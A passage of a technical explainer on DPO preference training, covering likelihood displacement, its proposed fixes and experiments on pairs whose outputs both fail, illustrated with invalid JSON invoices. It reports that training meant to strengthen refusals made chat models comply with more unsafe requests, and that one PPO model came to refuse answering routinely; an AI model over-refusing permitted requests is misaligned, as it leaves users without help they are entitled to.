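| Second policy | 4% | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.10 |

The second policy writes the well-made invoice A one-fifth as often as the reference policy. The accounting software will load nearly every file if the 95.4% consists mostly of B, and almost none if it consists mostly of D.

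*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one equation with two unknowns. When training aims at a finite preference probability, minimising the loss fixes the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. In the paper's example the ratio is 20, which is satisfied by probabilities of 40% and 2%, and also by 0.1% and 0.005%.

### A counterexample with three outputs

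Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, take the idea to its limit. Suppose only three outputs exist. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 50% each and $y_3$ nothing, and the dataset consists of one comparison, $y_1$ over $y_2$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the trained model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel:

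$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\Big) = \log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that assigns 10% probability to $y_1$, 0% to $y_2$ and 90% to $y_3$ therefore has zero loss, even though no labeler has compared $y_3$ with anything.

Now let $y_1$ be invoice A, $y_2$ the file with the missing brace and $y_3$ the plain English sentence, D. Before training, half the outputs were invalid. After training, 90% are invalid, although the loss is as low as possible. If $y_3$ were the clumsy but valid B, the same three probabilities after training would give an invalidity rate of zero.

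The example completes Xu and colleagues' proof that any policy that maximises the RLHF objective, with a reward model fitted to the pairs, also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they compare with DPO, could not produce the 90% policy, because the KL-regularised optimum assigns zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference policy. This is consistent with the earlier result that DPO and RLHF give the same log-ratio within a pair. RLHF also determines the pair's total probability, since its reward model scores every output.

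The contrast is less sharp with a real language model. The reference policy gives $y_3$ a small positive probability, and one comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ doesn't determine the reward model's score for $y_3$ either. If $y_3$ starts at 0.1%, it ends up nine times as probable as $y_1$ at the RLHF optimum when its score is $8.4\beta$ higher than that of $y_1$, which is only 0.84 points at $\beta = 0.1$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can overrate unfamiliar outputs. Unlike ordinary DPO, reinforcement learning samples outputs from the model during training, which gives a verifier a chance to catch the error by failing $y_3$.

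The theorem also concerns all policies that minimise the loss, including some that training will not find. If the model were a softmax over a lookup table, with one adjustable score per output, a DPO step would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. The probability of $y_1$ would rise at every step, so training would never reach the 90% policy. Training can lower the probability of $y_1$ only if the outputs share parameters, so that a change meant for one output also affects another. The outputs of a language model share nearly all their parameters.

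Xu and colleagues tested a small neural network with eight prompts and eight possible responses, one of them best for each prompt. Their random preference dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses that appeared in no comparison, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference. Although the test is tiny and 0.23 is far below 0.9, the result shows that ordinary gradient training can move probability in the direction that the counterexample allows.

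### One gradient step

We can see how sharing parameters can be harmful by looking at a single update. Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Each gradient has one number per parameter and points in the direction that raises its output's log-probability fastest.

The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its slope with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the gradient of $z$ is $\beta(g_w - g_l)$, because the reference policy doesn't change. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, with a learning rate $\eta$:

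$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

The upward and the downward push both act on the same parameters. To see what happens to each output, multiply the update by that output's own gradient. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-z)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-z)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

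*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent form of the first of these. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$ times a positive factor, so the gap never shrinks. The chosen output still becomes less probable whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient is longer.

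A model with two parameters could have $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. Up to a common factor, the chosen output's log-probability then changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected output's by $2 - 5 = -3$. The gap widens by 2, which improves the preference loss, but both outputs lose probability. When the chosen output becomes less likely while the loss improves, this is called likelihood displacement.

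### Programs that differ by one character

The gradient points to a further problem with pairs made by editing, such as a working program and a copy with one wrong character.

Suppose the chosen program computes a total as `quantity * unit_price` and the rejected one uses `quantity + unit_price`, with everything else identical. The tokens before the operator appear in the same context in both programs, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the operator, the update favours `*` over `+`, as intended. Both programs then continue with the same tokens, and the update raises the probability of those tokens after `*` and lowers it after `+`.

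These two pushes don't balance. A model usually predicts the next token less confidently in faulty code, so suppose the same token has a probability of 0.95 in the working program and 0.80 in the broken one. The push on a token's raw score, before the softmax, is proportional to one minus its probability, so the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20. If the model represents the two positions in nearly the same way, each push affects both positions almost equally, and the token becomes less probable in the working program too. Over a hundred later tokens, these losses can outweigh the gain at the operator.

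The position of the error matters here. In the pair A over C, only the end-of-output marker follows the brace, so the update can damage almost no shared text.

### Razin and colleagues: the tests behind the term

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Other researchers had already seen chosen outputs lose probability, and had attributed it to limited model capacity, long outputs or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed those complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers.

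Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Each model was first fine-tuned to give the preferred answer and then trained with DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained most include |
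|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to answers much worse than the chosen one, as in the first three rows, and benign when it moves to equally good answers, as in the last row. Under a hard constraint, the displacement in the last row may be no better than in the others. If a schema accepts only "Yes" or "No", then "yes" is invalid, and the model has gone from almost always writing the accepted form to almost never writing it.

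Their explanation starts with how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, $W_z$, and its raw score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. For a single pair of tokens, DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which most raises the scores of tokens whose lists line up with that difference.

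A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The tokens lie on a scale of agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, so training pushes $h$ towards agreement. If $h$ rises by one unit, the score of Yes rises by one, while No falls by one and Never falls by two. No gains on Never as intended, but Yes gains on both. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing happens when the chosen and rejected tokens' embeddings are so similar that subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes the chosen token distinctive.

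For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen output in the gradient step. The analysis simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, but its predictions were accurate. Three models were each trained separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with low scores.

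Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in the same test. The claim that near-identical pairs cause displacement therefore needs qualifying, because displacement depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses, and texts that look alike can have different representations. UltraFeedback pairs answers that different models gave to the same prompt, so it probably contains few pairs of programs that differ by one wrong character, and the test doesn't settle whether such pairs cause displacement.

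### When training to refuse made models comply

Razin and colleagues then looked for damage in a realistic setting. They used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose the preferred response when both were of the same kind.

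On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. If refusing is the requirement, Llama's invalidity rate rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, even though the training was meant only to lower it.

In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with No and Never, probability moved away from the chosen refusals, in this case to compliant responses. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both had higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

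The remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which raised refusal rates above the starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. For pass/fail training, this supports using pairs whose outputs the model can distinguish. Labeling one output a pass and the other a fail does not ensure that it can.

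### Work since 2025

Later papers largely accept that displacement happens but disagree about the cause. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute it to the shape of the loss. The logarithm is steep near zero, so lowering the probability of an already rare rejected response changes the loss far more than raising that of a common chosen one. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily, so other responses gained probability.

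Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, attribute the effect to a missing constraint. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem that penalises drift only on responses in the dataset, and that both responses in a pair tend to lose probability under the optimal policy for this problem. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the implicit reward fails to account for unseen responses because it is not normalised, and that the displacement is concentrated in a few outlier tokens.

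The similarity account also has recent support. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical weakness of DPO-style methods and associates it with pairs that are similar by measures computed from the model. It recommends using these pairs as a weaker signal rather than directly in the loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, orders training by difficulty and outperformed two established fixes for displacement with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

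Displacement is not necessarily a failure. DPO often improves a model's answers even as the chosen responses lose probability, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also notes. A text can have thousands of good summaries, so it hardly matters if training moves probability from one to another. The risk is greater for tasks like programming, where valid outputs are a small and irregular subset of plausible ones, because a small change to a valid program often makes it invalid.

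### Adding a likelihood term

The most common repair is to train on the chosen output directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen output, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The new term falls as the chosen output becomes more probable.

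Pang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers a program can check. Llama-2-70b-chat wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer, as winners, with solutions that didn't. If all 30 failed, they used a human-written solution as the winner.

| Training, one round | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
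| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The chosen solutions gained probability during training only when the loss included the extra term; otherwise they lost it. Supervised training alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, which may be why it did worse than the combination. After four rounds, each with new pairs, accuracy reached 81.6% and had nearly stopped improving. Preference pairs can thus substantially reduce the rate of invalid outputs, here from 44.4% to 18.4%, when they are built using a checker and the loss also raises the probability of the chosen output.

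*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) shows that minimising the combined loss corresponds to minimising the DPO loss subject to a floor on the average log-probability of the chosen outputs. The average can stay above this floor even if the probability of one chosen output collapses. For example, chosen outputs with probabilities of 90% and 0.1% on two prompts have the same average log-probability as chosen outputs at 3% each.

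Cho and colleagues object that the likelihood term dominates the DPO term. They calculate that at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it raises the chosen output's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, and continues to raise it after the DPO term has faded. In their small Qwen run, it drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference. But the factor of ten applies to a version that doesn't divide the likelihood term by length. Pang and colleagues' formula does, so for a 100-token solution the likelihood term starts with a weight of 0.01, against 0.05 for the DPO term.

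### Penalties and floors

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen output drops below its starting probability. In the notation used for DPO, its loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -s_\theta(x, y_w))\big)$$

This penalty discourages a fall in the chosen output's probability but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough fall in the rejected output's probability can offset it. With $\lambda = 5$, halving the chosen output's probability leaves the loss unchanged if the rejected output becomes 64 times less likely. Cho and colleagues also point out that the loss can approach its minimum while the chosen output's probability stays at its starting value. In their toy task, with four prompts and four responses each, DPOP stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but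 barely raised it on one prompt, and responses outside the pairs gained probability.

Their own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so driving the rejected output to zero earns only a limited reduction in the loss. A floor follows in two steps. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the mixture never falls below the original ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. Putting in the smallest value the mixture can take gives

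$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen output keeps at least half its original probability. With a single pair in the dataset, the only optimum gives the chosen output 100% probability, which rules out the 90% policy in the counterexample. However, the proofs cover only one pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and in those pairs the chosen output may keep less than half its original probability.

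Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| | DPO | DPOP | DPO+NLL | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5B model | 25.3% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| IFEval, 7B model | 72.7% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B model | 27.5% | 29.0% | 26.9% | 30.0% |

Bounded DPO leads throughout, but only by small margins, and each figure comes from a single training run. On the strictest IFEval measure, the small model fully satisfied 115 of 541 prompts after Bounded DPO and 101 after DPO. Adding the likelihood term to DPO gave slightly worse results than plain DPO on GSM8K, where Pang and colleagues had found an 11-point advantage for the term. Their model was 140 times larger and trained on its own solutions, so the term's benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

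### Controlling how the two probabilities move

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push against the rejected output by multiplying that output's term in the loss by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. In the two-parameter example, with $f = 0.5$, the chosen output's log-probability stays level instead of falling by 1. The rejected output's log-probability falls by 0.5 instead of 3, so the gap between the two widens by 0.5 instead of 2.

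The paper proves that this trade-off holds whenever the overlap between the two gradients is positive. With a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. For the rest, weakening the push makes the chosen output less probable than it would be under DPO. DPO-Shift therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum probability for the chosen output. It makes displacement less likely on most pairs, but it also makes the ranking less reliable.

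C2-DPO, the later name of the method in *C-3DPO*, supplies the missing second equation. It ties the two probabilities together so that they can't move in the same direction:

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)) = \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x))$$

Asadi and colleagues prove that for any $\varphi$ that always increases or always decreases, the optimum then gives the chosen output more probability than the reference policy did, and the rejected output less. In practice they use the logarithm, which keeps the product of the two probabilities constant. They penalize departures from the equation instead of enforcing it exactly, so training tends to move the probabilities this way but isn't guaranteed to. They report improvements over DPO with several language models.

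Even enforcing the target ratio exactly would leave most of the distribution unconstrained. In the example with reference probabilities of 2% and 1% and a target ratio of 20, the logarithmic version has its optimum at 6.3% and 0.3%. The chosen output's probability has roughly tripled and the pair is in the right order, but the remaining 93% of the probability could still be on invalid outputs.

### A floor under one output

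If the chosen output is valid and has a probability of at least $q$, the invalidity rate is at most $1 - q$. This bound is useful when the model has only a few possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No". For a program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, $q$ is about 0.0035%, so the bound allows 99.996% of outputs to be invalid. The true rate may be far lower, because a task usually has many valid programs, but a lower bound on the probability of one program gives no information about the others.

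If the chosen output is invalid, the floor on its probability limits how far the invalidity rate can fall. In the pair C over D, for example, suppose C, the file with the missing brace, starts at 30%. Bounded DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ would keep C at 15% or more, so the invalidity rate could not fall below 15%. Exactly enforcing the C2-DPO constraint would raise C above 30%.

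## Controlled experiments on pairs in which both outputs fail

If every pair in a dataset is like C over D, with a broken file preferred to something worse, the model never trains on a valid output, so any gain in validity has to come from generalisation. Researchers have tested this by training on such pairs alone and by removing them from an existing dataset, and their results seem to conflict.

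### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) simulated tasks for which nobody has a correct answer. Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered every training question ten times. The researchers threw away the correct answers, paired up the wrong ones and had a judge pick the less wrong answer in each pair. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment.

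To check the judge, they needed a measure of how wrong a wrong answer is. They chose four tasks with a reasonable proxy:

| Task | What the model does | Proxy for "less wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Finds the shortest route between two points in a network | How close the route's length is to the shortest |
| Knowledge Crosswords | Picks the option that fills three blanks correctly | Share of the three blanks that are correct |
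| Biographies | Writes a short life of a named person | Share of the stated facts that Wikipedia passages support |
| COM² | Answers multiple-choice questions about everyday events | Plausibility score from another model |

For the shortest path, the proxy is

$$1 - \frac{|w - w^*|}{w_{\text{worst}} - w^*}$$

where $w$ is the length of the proposed route, $w^*$ the shortest length and $w_{\text{worst}}$ the length of the longest route that visits no point twice. If the shortest route is 5 and the longest 14, a route of 8 scores 0.67 and a route of 11 scores 0.33. Biographies have no single right answer, so the researchers counted one as correct if more than 90% of its facts had support.

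GPT-4o judged the answers in three of the four labelling methods. In one, it compared two answers directly, in both orders. In the other two, it scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the half or the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps. The fourth method, the "oracle", took its labels directly from the proxy. Each method ran once on Llama's own wrong answers and once on a mixture from all three models, for eight runs per task. For comparison, the researchers also trained on pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

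| Task | Accuracy before training | After wrong-only training, range of eight runs | After right-over-wrong training (Llama's answers / mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 17.9% to 30.3% | 15.3% / 26.8% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% to 62.7% | 80.5% / 78.7% |
| COM² | 66.9% | 66.0% to 69.8% | 69.2% / 71.1% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 4.3% to 12.9% | not tested |

Training only on pairs of wrong answers can therefore make a model produce more right ones. The best shortest-path run more than doubled the accuracy, although about 70% of its answers were still wrong. The average gain over all runs and tasks was 4.5 points. Averaged over the three tasks other than biographies, the better of the two right-over-wrong versions gained 13.4 points and the best wrong-only recipe gained 6.4, so including right answers roughly doubled the gain.

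Training on an equal mixture of the two kinds of pair, with oracle labels and answers from all three models, raised scores on those tasks by about 13 points. This matched the gain from right-over-wrong pairs alone while using half as many of them, which would matter to a developer who has few correct answers.

These numbers are rough because the test sets were small. The shortest-path set had about 38 questions, so its rise from 14.2% to 30.3% is equivalent to solving six more. The other sets had about 62 questions each. The margin of error on the 30.3% could be as large as 15 points, depending on how strongly repeated answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

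### A flawed judge that beat the oracle

On the shortest-path task, training on the pairs with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's scores produced accuracies of 29.2% and 30.3%, compared with 18.2% and 22.6% for the oracle's pairs. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the proxy on only about 65% of its widest-gap pairs from Llama's answers. Across all tasks and runs, Yao and colleagues found essentially no correlation between label accuracy and the gain in correct answers.

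These results don't establish that label errors are harmless, because the two sets of pairs differed in more than their labels. The GPT-4o pairs had been filtered for wide gaps, and the oracle pairs apparently hadn't. The proxy also depends only on the final route, while GPT-4o could mark down an answer for faulty reasoning. With 38 questions, 11 points is about four questions.

The results also depended on information beyond the wrong answers themselves. GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama-3-8B, so its labels probably carried some knowledge of how to solve the problems. The researchers also needed the correct answers to decide which responses to discard. In pass/fail work, a verifier could do this filtering, but a developer training the strongest available model would have no stronger judge to rank the failures.

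Of five preference methods, only DPO worked on the shortest-path task without further tuning. SimPO collapsed in all six set-ups tried and IPO in four, while ORPO and SPPO made the model worse.

The gains in accuracy also barely transferred. After training on shortest paths, the researchers tested the same models on maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network at once. Accuracy, which is what counts for a hard constraint, rose only from 6.9% to about 8%, even though the average proxy score of the wrong answers rose from 0.11 to about 0.30.

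Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, improved a little. On shortest paths, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 65 points to between 47 and 60. A system that used the model's confidence to filter out wrong routes would still let many through.

### Removing pairs with two unsafe outputs

SafeRLHF is a dataset of paired responses with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe on its own, so researchers can count and remove the pairs in which both are unsafe. Xu and colleagues used the dataset to train Llama-2-7B to put safety first. If both responses were safe, they preferred the more helpful one. Otherwise they preferred the safer one, or the less harmful one if both were unsafe.

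They then removed pairs in two steps. The filters are cumulative, so the last row of the table comes from a dataset with neither kind of same-label pair. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's developers released.

| Training pairs | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
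| Without both-unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Without both-unsafe or both-safe pairs | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

For DPO, removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe cut the share of unsafe responses from 28.2% to 19.2% and made the model more helpful. Yao and colleagues' results would suggest that removing such pairs makes the model worse.

The bigger drop, from 19.2% to 4.2%, came from removing pairs with two safe responses. The helpfulness label decided which response won in those pairs, so training on them did not reward caution. Removing them also lowered helpfulness by more than 5 points. No run removed only the both-safe pairs, so the size of each effect may depend on the order in which the filters were applied.

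The finding is also consistent with the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed when both responses in a pair were refusals or both were non-refusals. Some of the improvement in Xu and colleagues' runs may therefore come from removing pairs whose two responses the model can't easily distinguish, whether or not the chosen response was unsafe.

Removing the both-unsafe pairs had the opposite effect on PPO, raising its share of unsafe responses from 0.5% to 7.4%. (The DPO and PPO runs started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the two methods shouldn't be compared directly in this table.) A plausible reason for the opposite effects is that comparing two unsafe responses helps PPO's reward model grade harm, and PPO then uses that reward model to score new responses, some of which are safe. DPO instead reinforces the less harmful response in each pair, even when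 both are unsafe.

After Xu and colleagues removed both kinds of same-label pair, the PPO model often refused to answer. They explain that the reward model then scored responses only on safety, and that refusing is always safe.

Besides filtering, Xu and colleagues had the model write new responses, labelled them with a learned reward model, trained on the resulting pairs and repeated the process. After four rounds, DPO's safety rate was 99.9%, but its helpfulness was as low as with both filters.

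All these safety rates come from a learned model that scores harmfulness, rather than a verifier that can determine definitively whether a response is safe. A rate of 99.9% means that the model flagged one response in a thousand as harmful, and it may have missed others.

### When "less wrong" leads to "right"

The two results are compatible if the effect of a comparison depends on the direction in which it pushes the model. A route of length 8 is better than a route of length 11 because it is shorter, and the correct route is shorter still. If the model learns to look for shorter routes, it will find the shortest more often, even though no training pair contained it.

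Suppose a model proposes routes of length 5, 8 and 11 with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and only 5 is correct. Training on the pair 8 over 11 triples the odds of 8 against 11. The result depends on what the model has generalised:

| Route length | Before | The model learns to favour shorter routes | The model learns only about these two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 10% | 35% | 9% |
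| 8 | 40% | 46% | 64% |
| 11 | 50% | 19% | 27% |
| Invalidity rate | 90% | 65% | 91% |

In the middle column, each step to a shorter route triples the odds, so the correct route gains more than the one the judge chose. In the last column, training raises one route's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The DPO loss on the pair is identical in both cases.

Pairs of harmful responses are different. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and both responses explain how to pick the lock, but one adds that this is illegal. The response with the warning is less bad, so a model that generalises from the pair may learn to add warnings. But adding warnings won't make a response safe unless it also leaves out the instructions, which neither output in the pair does.

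Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the experiments differ in their models, data and scoring. But the pattern within Yao and colleagues' results supports it. Wrong-only training did best on shortest paths, where it beat right-over-wrong training. It helped much less on Knowledge Crosswords, where an option with two correct blanks is just another wrong option, and right-over-wrong training did far better. Yao and colleagues had no measure of how wrong an answer was for two other datasets, of medical and college science questions, and wrong-only training did not usefully improve accuracy on either. Accuracy went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5% on the medical questions, and from 10.5% to between 6.8% and 10.8% on the science ones.

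### The invoice with the missing brace

C matches the valid invoice A but stops one brace early. Training on the pair C over D makes the text C shares with A more probable, which raises A's probability, but it also makes stopping early more probable, which lowers A's probability. Rejecting D can't counteract the early stopping, because D is an English sentence and never reaches the position where the brace belongs.

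With the starting probabilities used before, the model writes the text that A and C share half the time, and then adds the brace in 40% of cases. Suppose training moves 15 points of probability from D to this shared text and leaves the clumsy but valid B alone:

| | Before | Brace as likely as before (40%) | Brace half as likely (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 20% | 26% | 13% |
| B, valid | 30% | 30% | 30% |
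| C, missing brace | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| D, English sentence | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Invalidity rate | 50% | 44% | 57% |

The pair helps only if the chance of adding the brace stays above about 31%. Since the update always pushes that chance down, the middle column shows a best case.

The pair is more useful when the model starts out worse. If the model wrote English sentences 97% of the time and the shared text only 3%, A would have a probability of 1.2%. Training that raised the shared text to 50% would raise A to 10%, even if it also halved the probability of the brace. So a developer could reasonably use pairs like C over D while the model hardly ever attempts JSON, but should drop them once most failures are near misses like C. Pairs like A over C then target the remaining error directly.

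### How good the chosen output has to be

If the direction of a comparison can matter this much, a pair's value can't depend only on the gap between its outputs. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of the gap and of absolute quality separately. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the rejected ones, DPO's performance hardly changed, whereas better chosen responses consistently improved it. Performance also improved when they held the gap constant and raised the quality of both responses. On that evidence, A over B is a more valuable pair than C over D, even if a labeler would find them equally easy to rank.

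Their theory shows why. If the chosen outputs come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, each output's score is the log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived, and the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the rejected outputs are samples from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the optimum is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen outputs. The optimal model therefore imitates the chosen outputs, including the failures. If 30% of the chosen outputs are invalid, 30% of the model's outputs will be invalid too.

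Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that a good response can't gain probability if it appears in no comparison. Taken literally, this would rule out the result on the shortest-path task, where accuracy rose although the data contained no correct answers. The theorem can hold only if training adjusts each response separately, as in a lookup table. For a language model, it is better read as a warning that the loss doesn't directly raise the probability of a valid output missing from the comparisons.

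One way to act on the quality of the chosen output is to change the loss. Anchored Preference Optimization, or APO, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024, has two main versions. Writing $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the DPO scores $s_\theta$ of the chosen and the rejected output, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

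APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data whose chosen outputs are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected output's faster, and it suits data whose chosen outputs are worse than what the model usually writes.

When C is preferred over D, APO-down at least avoids rewarding a broken file. But to choose this loss, the developer has to know that C is broken, and the pair doesn't record that. A verifier could supply this information, and so could annotators who are allowed to reject both outputs. Even then, training could shift probability from C and D to other invalid files.

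### How common these pairs are

Llama-3-8B started at 14.2% accuracy on the shortest-path problems, so both outputs would be invalid in at least 74% of pairs drawn from the model. The true share would be higher, because failures cluster on the harder questions.

Instructions with several requirements have the same problem, even for models that follow each requirement fairly well. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, sampled five responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among prompts with fewer than five constraints, 59% yielded a pair whose chosen response met every constraint, compared with only 23% of prompts with five or more. Some of the shortfall comes from prompts where all five responses did equally well or badly and so couldn't form a ranked pair. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the best response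 raised the figures to 81% and 28%, so rewriting barely helped when there were five or more constraints.

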